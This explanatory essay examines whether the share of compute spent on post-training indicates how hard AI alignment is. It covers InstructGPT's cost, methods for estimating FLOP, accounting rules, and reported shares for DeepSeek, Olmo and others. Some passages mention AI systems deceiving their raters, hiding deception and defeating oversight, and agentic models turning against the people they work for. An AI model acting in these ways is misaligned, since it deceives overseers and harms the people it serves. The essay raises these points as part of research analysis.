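# What the share of compute spent on post-training reveals about alignment difficulty

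## Post-training, and why its low cost was taken as good news

Developers build a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. Post-training is all the training that follows, in which the model imitates example answers, gets feedback on its own answers, and undergoes reinforcement learning. Both stages use computing power, or compute, which developers count in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The post-training share is the fraction of training compute used in the second stage.

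People who study AI safety care about this fraction because developers do much of their alignment work, making a model behave as intended, during post-training. In 2022 OpenAI reported that post-training one of its models had taken less than 2% as much compute as pretraining it, and presented this as an encouraging result about alignment. Post-training's share has since grown considerably. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Nathan Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training accounts for more than half of all the compute that Anthropic and OpenAI use. It is far from obvious that this share indicates how hard alignment is, but if a small share was a sign that the problem is easy, a large one should be a sign that it is hard.

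### From base model to assistant

Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but has been trained only to continue text, not to carry out requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give an example, which they note is hand-picked, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They prompted GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion parameters, for a short story in French about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments of the same sort. That is a plausible continuation of a web page of writing exercises, but it doesn't give the user a story.

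Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest remedy. People write good answers to a range of prompts, and further training makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. The training algorithm is much the same as in pretraining, but the dataset is far smaller and far more carefully chosen.

Writing good answers is slow, though, and people can often recognise a better answer more easily than they can write one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. The language model produces several answers to one prompt, and people rank them. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the language model answers many new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores. OpenAI used PPO for this last step.

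Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem or a test suite for code, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Developers use it mainly to make models better at reasoning, programming and other tasks with checkable results. Some developers also add a midtraining stage between pretraining and post-training, in which the model continues next-token prediction on selected data. They differ on whether to count this stage as pretraining or post-training.

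The mix of these methods has changed a lot. In Lambert's history, the recipe of 2022 and 2023 was SFT, then training a reward model, then reinforcement learning against it. By 2024 developers had added more stages, including RLVR. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, whose recipe centred on large-scale reinforcement learning, and by 2026 some developers were training many specialist models and merging them into one.

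According to Lambert, the term "post-training" started inside OpenAI and became prominent in 2023 with the release of GPT-4, when the company wrote of a "post-training alignment process". Lambert's own definition is about making base models more useful for downstream tasks. A model can become more useful without becoming better behaved, so it matters which description fits the compute being counted.

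### What it would mean for alignment to be hard

Researchers' views on how difficult alignment is range from "nearly done" to "impossible". Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides that range into three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques such as RLHF are already largely sufficient for advanced AI. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, and preventing it is achievable but requires a substantial scientific and engineering effort. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so they should not build it. Anthropic warns that early evidence could mislead, because the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists.

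Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) offers a finer scale, expanding on a thread by the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah. Martin defines alignment difficulty as how much complexity and effort it takes to align an AI system's behaviour, objectives and decisions with human values, well enough to reduce the dangers of unaligned systems. Each level corresponds to the technique that would be enough to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape the world.

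| Level | What suffices | What the world is like if so |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, without plainly bad goals | Even superhuman systems follow the common-sense meaning of their instructions |
| 2 | RLHF | Diligent human feedback covers the edge cases |
| 3 | Constitutional AI | Human feedback is too thin a signal, and AI-generated feedback has to extend it |
| 4 | Scalable oversight | People need AI help to judge work that they could not judge alone |
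| 5 | Scalable oversight with AI research assistance | Aligned AIs also have to help invent better oversight |
| 6 | Oversight with advanced interpretability | Good behaviour can hide deception, so overseers must look inside the model |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous models in containment | Models routinely defeat oversight, and researchers must learn why misalignment arises |
| 8 | Theory worked out in advance | Capabilities jump too suddenly for experiments to be safe or useful |
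| 9 | A new paradigm in place of deep learning | Even fundamental changes to deep learning systems do not align them |
| 10 | Nothing | Aligning a superintelligence is impossible in principle |

The levels are only an ordering, and Martin suspects big jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8. He placed GPT-4 between levels 2 and 3, roughly where the techniques then in use also stood, and thought a slightly stronger successor might already need level 5.

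This scale ranks levels by the kind of technique that works, not by compute. A hard level may need little compute, since the theory that level 8 calls for might take decades of thought and hardly any training. The order of the easier levels is also disputed. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied to Martin that simple prompting, which involves no training, would still work in worlds too hard for RLHF, because human feedback directly selects for answers that deceive the people giving it. Martin agreed that this holds if deception arises by default, but thought that RLHF does better in easy worlds, where the approximations it learns are good enough. On Wentworth's view, more RLHF could leave a model less safe.

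A second way to describe difficulty is by what one has to give up. Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano was worried about a tension between making an AI robustly try to do what its user wants and making it competent. In the LessWrong forum's entry, the tax ranges from none, where there is no reason to deploy an unaligned system, to a maximum, where aligning a system destroys all of its performance.

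The first measurements on language models suggested that alignment had few downsides. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) counted a model as aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. They gave models of different sizes a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. With the prompt, the larger models behaved better and lost little or no ability, but the small ones performed worse. The prompt required no post-training compute. The researchers cautioned that more intensive interventions might still have downsides.

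In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work on RLHF, separates lost performance, development expense (researchers' time, compute, and pay for human feedback), and delay before release. Post-training compute is only one part of development expense. Leike also notes that if a permanent solution to alignment exists, finding it would be a one-time expense that does not belong in the budget for aligning today's models. The tax on a current model can therefore be low while the larger problem remains unsolved.

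### What InstructGPT cost and what it achieved

The 2% figure comes from InstructGPT, the set of models that Ouyang and colleagues made by post-training GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts for SFT and ranked model outputs on 33,000 prompts to train the reward model. The reinforcement learning used a further 31,000 prompts without any human labels.

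The researchers gave compute in petaflop/s-days, one of which is a million billion operations per second kept up for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640 of them. SFT on the largest model took 4.9 and RLHF took 60. That makes

(4.9 + 60) / 3,640 ≈ 1.8%,

with RLHF responsible for more than nine tenths of the post-training bill. (Divide by the whole run instead of by pretraining alone and the answer is 1.75%, so at this size the choice of denominator hardly matters.) Ouyang and colleagues also wrote that data collection and experimental runs, taken together with the rest, came to a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost, but they put no number on that total.

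This small amount of training improved the model a great deal. Contractors compared answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers, and preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of cases. More surprisingly, they also preferred an InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

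Some of this gap reflects how bad a raw base model is at acting as an assistant. Giving GPT-3 a few worked examples in its prompt lowered the large InstructGPT's win rate from 85% to 71%, which is still a clear win. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, which suggests that the training contractors weren't just rewarding a model trained to satisfy their own taste.

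At first, alignment training made the model worse at several standard tests of question answering and translation, a loss known as an alignment tax. Mixing some pretraining text back into the reinforcement learning removed most of the loss, and Ouyang and colleagues called their results "good news for RLHF as a low-tax alignment technique".

InstructGPT's behaviour improved only in part. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request it did no better, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, its outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. It also showed no improvement on tests of social bias. Ouyang and colleagues had trained it to follow instructions, and they said that perhaps its greatest limitation was that it mostly did what users told it to, even when this could cause harm.

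### From a small bill to an easy problem

The first lesson that Ouyang and colleagues drew was that "the cost of increasing model alignment is modest relative to pretraining". That claim is only about improving alignment. They concluded that, for the tasks OpenAI's customers had at the time, more alignment work on existing models was a better investment than training a larger model. They acknowledged that their approach did not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

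A few months later, OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, brought the figure to a wider audience. They wrote that fine-tuning had taken less than 2% of GPT-3's pretraining compute and about 20,000 hours of human feedback, or roughly ten years of full-time work for one person. They took this as evidence of "a lot of low-hanging fruit" in alignment-focused fine-tuning and hoped that other companies would invest more. They also described InstructGPT as "quite far from fully aligned". One reason they gave for the job having been comparatively easy was that people could judge most of the tasks easily, and they said OpenAI did not expect RLHF to be enough to align artificial general intelligence.

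Leike has come closer to treating how little post-training requires as a reason for optimism. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he counted it among the favourable developments of recent years that developers can fine-tune language models with fairly little data. By early 2026, when he was working at Anthropic, he had stronger evidence. In *Alignment is not solved*, he reports that a modest set of examples, prompts and reward data reduced one worrying class of behaviour, in which models acting as agents turn against the people they work for, to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests. This is a serious argument that current models are easy to steer, but it is based on the size of a specific intervention and the resulting change in behaviour, not on the share of compute spent on post-training. Leike also describes present work as alignment "on easy mode", since people can still read and understand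 what the models produce.

So the inference from a low share to an easy problem goes further than either of the 2022 documents. Written out, it needs three premises:

1. Post-training is alignment training.
2. The compute that post-training uses measures the effort that alignment takes.
3. The model that came out was aligned.

If all three premises are true, aligning GPT-3 took about a fiftieth of the effort of pretraining it. Each premise needs its own test, because any one could be false even if the others are true.

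The first was nearly true of InstructGPT, which was post-trained on human demonstrations and preferences, although the contractors rewarded usefulness as well as good behavior. RLVR makes it much more doubtful. The second was already shaky in 2022. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike roughly guesses that InstructGPT's total development cost was 5% to 20% of GPT-3's, about three to eleven times the ratio for compute. The work took about nine months. He thought most of the development cost would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. If so, a bigger pretraining run would have reduced the relative cost of alignment without making alignment easier.

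Whether the third premise holds depends on the standard one sets. InstructGPT was much better than GPT-3 at doing what customers asked, but fell short of OpenAI's own idea of full alignment. Later models do far better, as even some pessimists say. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by an Anthropic researcher, describes most current models as "pretty well aligned" but, as the title says, still considers alignment unsolved. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise says that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, but too slowly to match the rising stakes. Using the 2% as a forecast therefore also requires assuming that the compute needed to make a model behave well when people can check its work is a guide to the compute needed when they cannot.

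## How the share is calculated

OpenAI published how much compute each stage of InstructGPT took, so calculating the 1.8% share took only addition and division. Companies rarely disclose these figures now, so outsiders estimate them from the size of a model and the amount of text it processes. The choices they make in doing so can change the result severalfold.

### From tokens to operations

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. To process a token, the model uses each of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in about one multiplication and one addition. With N parameters, that makes about 2N FLOP, the cost of a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and costs about twice as much. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) sets out the sum: 2N + 4N = 6N per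 token. Pretraining on D tokens therefore costs about

6ND.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any given token, and for those N means the active ones.

The same formula covers SFT. For a model with 100 billion parameters, two passes over a million example answers of 5,000 tokens each take 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is tiny compared with any large pretraining run.

RL costs more per token because the model has to write the text that it then learns from. Writing takes a forward pass, or 2N per token generated. Learning takes the usual 6N per token trained on. Then there is the cost of scoring:

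RL compute ≈ 2N × (tokens generated) + 6N × (tokens trained on) + scoring.

If the developer trains on everything the model generates and scores it with an automatic check that uses almost no compute, the total is 8N per token. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, count 10N for small chess-playing models that they took through both stages. The extra 2N is for running the text through a frozen reference model, and without that step their estimate is also 8N. *sGPO* (2026) also derives 10N but uses 12N to allow for software overhead. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* counts only the 6N for learning. The compute counted for the same RL run can therefore be twice as high in one paper as in another.

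The number of tokens generated can differ from the number trained on. *sGPO* starts with a profiling pass in which the model writes eight answers to every question and trains on none of them. Generating these answers takes 2N FLOPs per token.

Scoring takes a significant share of RL compute when a second model does it. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) split RL compute into generation, learning and scoring for small models trained on mathematics. When simple rules scored the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model, learning took about 72% of the RL compute in the best runs. When a 7-billion-parameter reward model did the scoring, learning took about 44%. The share fell because the reward model was more than twice the size of the trained model and had to read everything it wrote, not because the trained model was learning less per token. Wilhelm and Kao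 ask researchers to publish the three parts separately, since this difference can't be seen in the total.

### A worked example

Take a model with 100 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens of pretraining text. Pretraining costs

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The developer then runs RL with 50 million rollouts, each a complete attempt at a task, and each 10,000 tokens long. That is 5 × 10¹¹ tokens. At 8N per token they cost

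8 × 10¹¹ × (5 × 10¹¹) = 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

Dividing RL by pretraining gives a ratio, r, of 0.044. The post-training share is r/(1 + r), because the denominator has to include post-training too, and here it is 4.3%. (This leaves out SFT, which would add less than a tenth of a percentage point.)

If the rollouts run to 100,000 tokens, as they might on a long programming task, RL uses 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, r is 0.44 and the share is 31%. The model's intended behaviour has not changed. The developer may have kept the same standards and the same number of attempts, with the model writing ten times as much on each attempt.

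The size of the model doesn't affect either result, because N cancels when both stages run on the same model. Measured in FLOP, r is then four thirds of the number of tokens generated during RL divided by the number of pretraining tokens. In this example, RL uses as much compute as pretraining at 11.25 trillion tokens, which is about 1.1 billion of the shorter rollouts or 110 million of the longer ones.

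The share also depends on how much compute is counted per token, though less than on the length of the rollouts. With the shorter rollouts, the share would be 3.2% at 6N per token and 6.3% at 12N.

All these formulas ignore the part of attention's cost that grows with the length of the text. Attention is the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the ones before it. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) uses a formula in which the attention layers' cost per token includes a term equal to the sequence length divided by the model's hidden size (the width of its internal vectors). For a hidden size of 10,000, that term is 1 at 10,000 tokens and 10 at 100,000, while the terms added to it total between 1 and 2. Attention layers of this kind would therefore cost four or five times as much per token on the longer rollouts, so 31% is probably too low.

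The share is post-training compute divided by the combined total, and it is easily confused with the ratio of post-training compute to original training compute. The two were almost equal at InstructGPT's scale, but they diverge as post-training grows. When a developer spends equally on both stages, the ratio is 100% and the share is 50%. When it spends ten times as much on post-training, the ratio is 1,000% and the share is about 91%. European regulators use the ratio. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal obligations only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute, which is equivalent to a share of 25%.

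### Operations, chip time and money

Developers pay for chips by the hour, whether or not the chips are busy. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to estimate the compute behind a model for the purposes of the EU's AI Act. Besides the 6ND formula, the European Commission gives one that starts from the hardware:

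FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the work achieves, and it is much lower when a model generates text than when it learns. A model generates one token at a time, so the chip spends most of its time fetching data from memory rather than doing arithmetic. Rollouts also differ in length, so chips that finish early may sit idle until the longest rollout in the batch is done. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) found that in one recorded training run, chips spent about half their total time waiting for the slowest worker.

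Suppose generation runs at 5% utilisation and everything else at 40%. Dividing each cost by its utilisation gives the chip time it takes up, expressed as the FLOP those chips could have done at full speed. With the shorter rollouts:

- Pretraining: 9 × 10²⁴ / 0.4 = 2.25 × 10²⁵
- Learning from rollouts: 3 × 10²³ / 0.4 = 7.5 × 10²³
- Generating rollouts: 1 × 10²³ / 0.05 = 2 × 10²⁴

RL now accounts for 11% of the total instead of 4.3%. With the longer rollouts it accounts for more than half.

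| | 10,000-token rollouts | 100,000-token rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| RL compute | 4 × 10²³ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Share of FLOP | 4.3% | 31% |
| Share of chip time | 11% | 55% |

So one could truthfully say either that this developer spends less than half as much on RL as on pretraining, or that it spends more on RL than on pretraining.

The assumed utilisation rates are plausible for RL in practice. *RollPacker* (2025) timed the RL of a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 chips and found that generation took about 70% of each step, scoring 5–13% and learning 21–23%. If generation did a third as much arithmetic as learning, as 2N and 6N imply, its utilisation rate was about a tenth of learning's, compared with an eighth in the example. *NgramRL* (2026) still describes generation as taking up to 70% or more of a step.

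Better engineering can reduce the chip time that post-training takes. *NgramRL* and *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* both use speculative decoding, in which a method that needs little compute predicts the next few tokens and the model checks them all at once. This saves time but no arithmetic, and wrong predictions add a little. A developer who adopts it will see post-training's share of chip time fall while its share of FLOP stays the same or rises slightly.

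If a developer rents the same chips at the same price for both stages, each stage's share of spending equals its share of chip time. With chips that rent for $2 an hour and have a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, pretraining in the example costs about $12.5 million and RL with the shorter rollouts about $1.5 million. Outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation, and their spending estimates depend heavily on that guess. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a utilisation of 15–35% for pretraining and SFT. For RL they assume 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Using the geometric mean of each range's endpoints, RL with the shorter rollouts accounts for 9% of spending with the main text's figures and 24% with the appendix's.

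### What to count, and on which side

Formulas for the share are useful only after someone has decided which work belongs to which stage, and there is no agreement on how to classify some of it. It can also be unclear what a developer's total includes. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the LessWrong forum, backslashN (2026) points out that it took a clarification on Twitter to establish that this figure included RL. The total alone doesn't show what share of the compute went to post-training.

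Midtraining is the clearest case of a disputed boundary. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term "lacks a standard definition" and that the stage typically uses less data than pretraining and more than fine-tuning. *OctoThinker* (2025) also finds no agreed definition, and lists uses that include extending how much text a model can handle, adding languages or subjects, and preparing the model for post-training. Some of these sound like more pretraining, and the last sounds like the start of post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) treats midtraining as a separate stage, but Kaplan calls RL the second stage of training, which, taken literally, puts midtraining in the first.

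Adding a trillion tokens of midtraining to the example uses another 6 × 10²³ FLOP, 1.5 times as much as RL with the shorter rollouts, and brings the total to 10²⁵. The post-training share is 4% if midtraining counts as pretraining and 10% if it counts as post-training. Some developers now also do part of their alignment training before post-training starts, so the post-training share may not include all of it.

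Estimates differ on whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for use in training. Epoch AI leaves it out, though it notes that for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, generating the data took about 25% as much compute as pretraining. The European Commission counts it unless the data are public, and includes the compute used for samples that developers discard. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. If the model writes its own data and the samples are equally long, each token kept takes 20N of compute to generate and 6N to train on. Leaving out generation would therefore omit more than three quarters of the compute used for this kind of fine-tuning.

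The rules for distillation have an even larger effect. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model, often a bigger or more heavily trained one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The European Commission does not require developers to count the teacher's training towards the student's total, but it does require them to count the training of any models whose weights they merge into one. Suppose a developer makes ten specialist models from the example's base model, each with its own RL run of 4 × 10²³ FLOP. If the developer merges their weights, the post-training share is 31%. If the developer instead has the specialists write 100 billion tokens of answers and fine-tunes the base model on those, the share is 0.9%, even though the same ten RL runs contributed to both finished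 models and the two might behave very similarly.

Developers also build several models on one base. If five releases each use 4 × 10²³ FLOP of RL, each has a share of 4.3% when all the pretraining compute is counted toward it. Their combined share is 18% when pretraining is counted once. The combined share therefore grows over a year of updates to the same base model. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, suggests in its *Issue Brief* that developers report only the best variant of each base model in a given period, such as six months, which would leave much of this post-training compute unreported.

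Both bodies wrote their rules to identify models powerful enough to need scrutiny, and the rules are less suited to measuring the share of compute spent on post-training. The European Commission lets developers leave out the training of reward models, evaluations, and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, so the total omits some compute that plainly goes towards safety. Both sets of rules also allow large errors. The Commission allows an error of 30%. The Frontier Model Forum accepts any approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, which, read literally, would let a developer with the shorter rollouts leave out RL altogether.

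### Most of the compute goes elsewhere

Failed and exploratory runs are the biggest omission. The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded versions of a model because nothing from them ends up in the final one, and the European Commission excludes experiments that help only by teaching the researchers something. Both exclusions make sense if the aim is to describe a finished model, but they leave out the compute a developer spends on failed attempts to get a model to behave well.

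Denain and Wu estimated what share of companies' research and development compute goes to the final training runs of released models, counting pretraining and post-training together. Their estimates were 9.6% for OpenAI and, among Chinese developers, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total R&D compute spending from their January 2026 stock market listing documents. The totals were $141 million for MiniMax and $216 million for Z.ai, each over a twelve-month period ending in 2025. They then estimated the FLOP used for each model the company released in a twelve-month window starting one quarter later, to allow for the delay between training and release. To convert FLOP into dollars, they divided by the chips' peak speed and assumed utilisation, then multiplied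 by a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values from these ranges to see how uncertain the result was.

The OpenAI figure is for 2024 and rests on weaker evidence. Epoch AI put the company's R&D compute at $5 billion, based on press reports of investor documents that still contained projections for the last quarter. It estimated the cost of the largest final run, for GPT-4.5, from the probable size of the cluster and the length of the run. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, it assumed that training took 1% to 30% as much compute as their base models. The estimate can't be used to find the post-training ratio, because it already includes a wide guess at that ratio.

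The three percentages are rough for other reasons too. Denain and Wu's final runs include video generators, and one of these, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's total. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's figure would be about 12%, although that is a lower bound because the R&D spending on them stays in the denominator. The percentages also measure spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP. OpenAI's budget has also grown enormously since 2024, and Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Still, only very large errors would make final runs the bulk of R&D spending at all three companies.

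Post-training's share of a company's R&D compute spending can't be worked out from its final runs alone. Suppose that RL takes 11% of the cost of those runs, as in the example, and that the runs take 9.6% of R&D compute spending. The RL in them then accounts for about 1% of R&D compute spending. The other 90% might have gone almost entirely to pretraining experiments or almost entirely to RL experiments, so post-training's share of the total could be anywhere from 1% to 91%. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training takes more than half of all the compute Anthropic and OpenAI use. That estimate is far higher than InstructGPT's 1.8%, but the difference doesn't show that the share has grown, because the InstructGPT figure covers only a single final run.

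A share based on final runs can also be the same for a company that develops a training method and one that copies it. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier can learn from others what works and skip much of the experimentation, although their three cases are too few to show it. If one company spends years finding a training method that makes models behave well and another applies it after reading about it, the two could report the same post-training share.

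Better records would settle some of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their compute, and gives a snapshot of the company's own allocation. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want each company to log every workload in chip-hours, including abandoned experiments. Their scheme would then sort the compute by purpose, into capabilities research and everything else, regardless of training stage.

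## Reported shares from 2022 to 2026

Developers that publish compute figures use different units and count different stages, so the table gives each figure's unit and source. The ratio is post-training compute divided by pretraining compute, and the share is post-training compute divided by total compute.

| Model | Date | Ratio | Share | Unit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 1.8% | 1.75% | FLOP | Disclosed |
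| o1 | 2024 | under 10% | under 9% | FLOP | Estimate by Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.19% | 0.18% | Chip-hours | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 5.5% | 5% | Chip-hours | Disclosed |
| o3 | April 2025 | up to about 100% | up to about 50% | FLOP | Launch claim combined with the o1 estimate |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | near 100% | near 50% | Not stated | Launch claim |
| Olmo 3 (32B) | November 2025 | 19% | 16% | Days | Disclosed |
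| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | over 10% | over 9% | "Cost" | Disclosed |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | over 100% | over 50% | Not stated | Launch claim |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | unknown | unknown | | Pretraining figures only |

The post-training share has grown since 2022, but the size of the increase depends on which figures one trusts. The highest share based on a developer's own figures for both pre-training and post-training is Olmo 3's 16%, which measures calendar time rather than compute. Every figure near or above 50% relies on a company's statements at a product launch.

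### Open models

DeepSeek's series is the easiest to follow because the company has published figures for several closely related models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for context extension (training the model to handle longer texts) and 5,000 for post-training. Post-training took 0.18% of the total, about a tenth of InstructGPT's share. At the report's assumed price of $2 an hour, post-training cost $10,000 of a total of about $5.6 million.

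Different counting rules would give a much higher figure. The share is 4.4% if post-training includes context extension, which many developers would call midtraining. V3 also learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 models. The 5,000 hours can't include training those models, since DeepSeek has reported about 147,000 chip-hours for training R1 on top of V3's base model. Adding that many hours for one R1 model, while still not counting context extension as post-training, would make the share 5.2%.

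R1's figure also allows a rare check on an outside estimate, the only kind of figure available for most closed models. Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with RL alone, used a fifth as much compute for RL as its base model, V3, used for pretraining. But R1's training took only 5.5% as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining. To do a fifth of the arithmetic in those chip-hours, the chips would have had to work 3.6 times as fast as they did in pretraining. Chips normally do less arithmetic per hour in RL, so Epoch AI's figure is probably several times too high.

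A year after V3, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) described low post-training compute as a weakness of open models, and reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of pretraining compute. If the pretraining figure is V3's 2.664 million chip-hours, post-training took more than 266,000 chip-hours, over fifty times as many as V3's post-training.

That reading is probably right. DeepSeek made V3.2 by continuing to train an earlier model on about 946 billion tokens, which is 6% of the 14.8 trillion it had used for V3. Ten per cent of the cost of that continuation would be a strangely small sum to advertise. It is less clear what the 10% covers, because one passage gives the figure for post-training as a whole and another gives it for RL. DeepSeek also used large-scale RL to train specialist models in six domains, then used them to generate training data for the final model. If the 10% excludes the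 specialists' training, the full post-training share could be considerably higher.

The next generation had a much larger pretraining run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens for the larger model, V4-Pro, so pretraining took

6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The same formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3, which has 37 billion active parameters. If DeepSeek had spent exactly 10% of V3's pretraining compute on post-training V3.2 and then spent the same amount on V4-Pro, the ratio would have fallen to 3.4%. To keep the ratio at 10%, DeepSeek would have had to roughly triple its post-training compute.

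It may well have done so. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists, each with SFT and then RL, and combined them by on-policy distillation. The student model writes its own answers, a specialist in the subject calculates how likely it would have been to choose each possible next token, and the student adjusts its probabilities to match. By the usual rules, this takes compute of about 10N per token, with 2N for the student's writing, 2N for the specialist's reading and 6N for learning, in addition to the compute used to train the specialists. *DeepSeek-V4* describes these steps but does not give the token counts needed to calculate the total. A ratio of 10% would correspond to about 2.5 trillion tokens of RL at 8N each, or 250 billion for each of ten specialists.

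Changes in the model's design also affect post-training's share of compute. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs only 27% as many FLOP per token as V3.2, even though it has more active parameters. Very long rollouts therefore take much less compute than they would have a few months earlier, so a developer that kept the number and length of its rollouts the same would see post-training's share fall.

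The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its data and code along with its models, reports its costs in days. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the cost of training a 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. This equals 1.375 million chip-hours, or 56 days on 1,024 chips. Post-training took about nine of those days, or 16%. This includes several runs of each stage, because the researchers had less theory to guide post-training, particularly RL, and had to search for good settings for each base model. The 16% thus includes some experiments that figures for final runs leave out. It may also differ from the share of chip-hours, since some stages may not have used every chip. *Olmo 3* says only that pretraining accounts for most of the chip-hours, while post-training and the repeated testing of intermediate versions take "a non-trivial share".

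### Claims that reinforcement learning has caught up

According to Epoch AI, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute when European legislators were drafting the AI Act. Epoch AI estimates that the RL behind o1 took less than 10% as much compute as pretraining GPT-4o, though it isn't certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o. When OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, it said it had increased training compute for RL by another order of magnitude. The table's figure for o3, less than 100%, is ten times the upper bound for o1, so it is only an upper bound too. If o1's true ratio was 1%, o3's was 10%.

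Epoch AI also reported that compute for this kind of training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- or fivefold a year. Those rates can't continue for long. If RL compute started at R1's 5.5% of pretraining compute and grew tenfold every four months while pretraining compute grew 4.5-fold a year, RL would match pretraining in six to seven months and use about twelve times as much compute after a year. Eleven months after R1, DeepSeek reported a figure of "over 10%". That is a minimum, but DeepSeek would surely have said so if the real figure had been anywhere near 1,000%.

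At the launch of Grok 4, xAI said it had run RL at the scale of pretraining. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that RLVR had almost caught up with pretraining for Grok 4, and possibly for GPT-5. This estimate may not be independent of xAI's statement, since outsiders had little information besides the launch. The commenter adds that newer servers, which link 72 chips instead of eight, should make RLVR more efficient relative to pretraining, which would lower its share of chip time.

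It also treats the catching-up as a one-time gain. While RL is a small part of total compute, a developer can increase it tenfold without raising the total much. Once RL is half the total, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, even if pretraining stays the same size.

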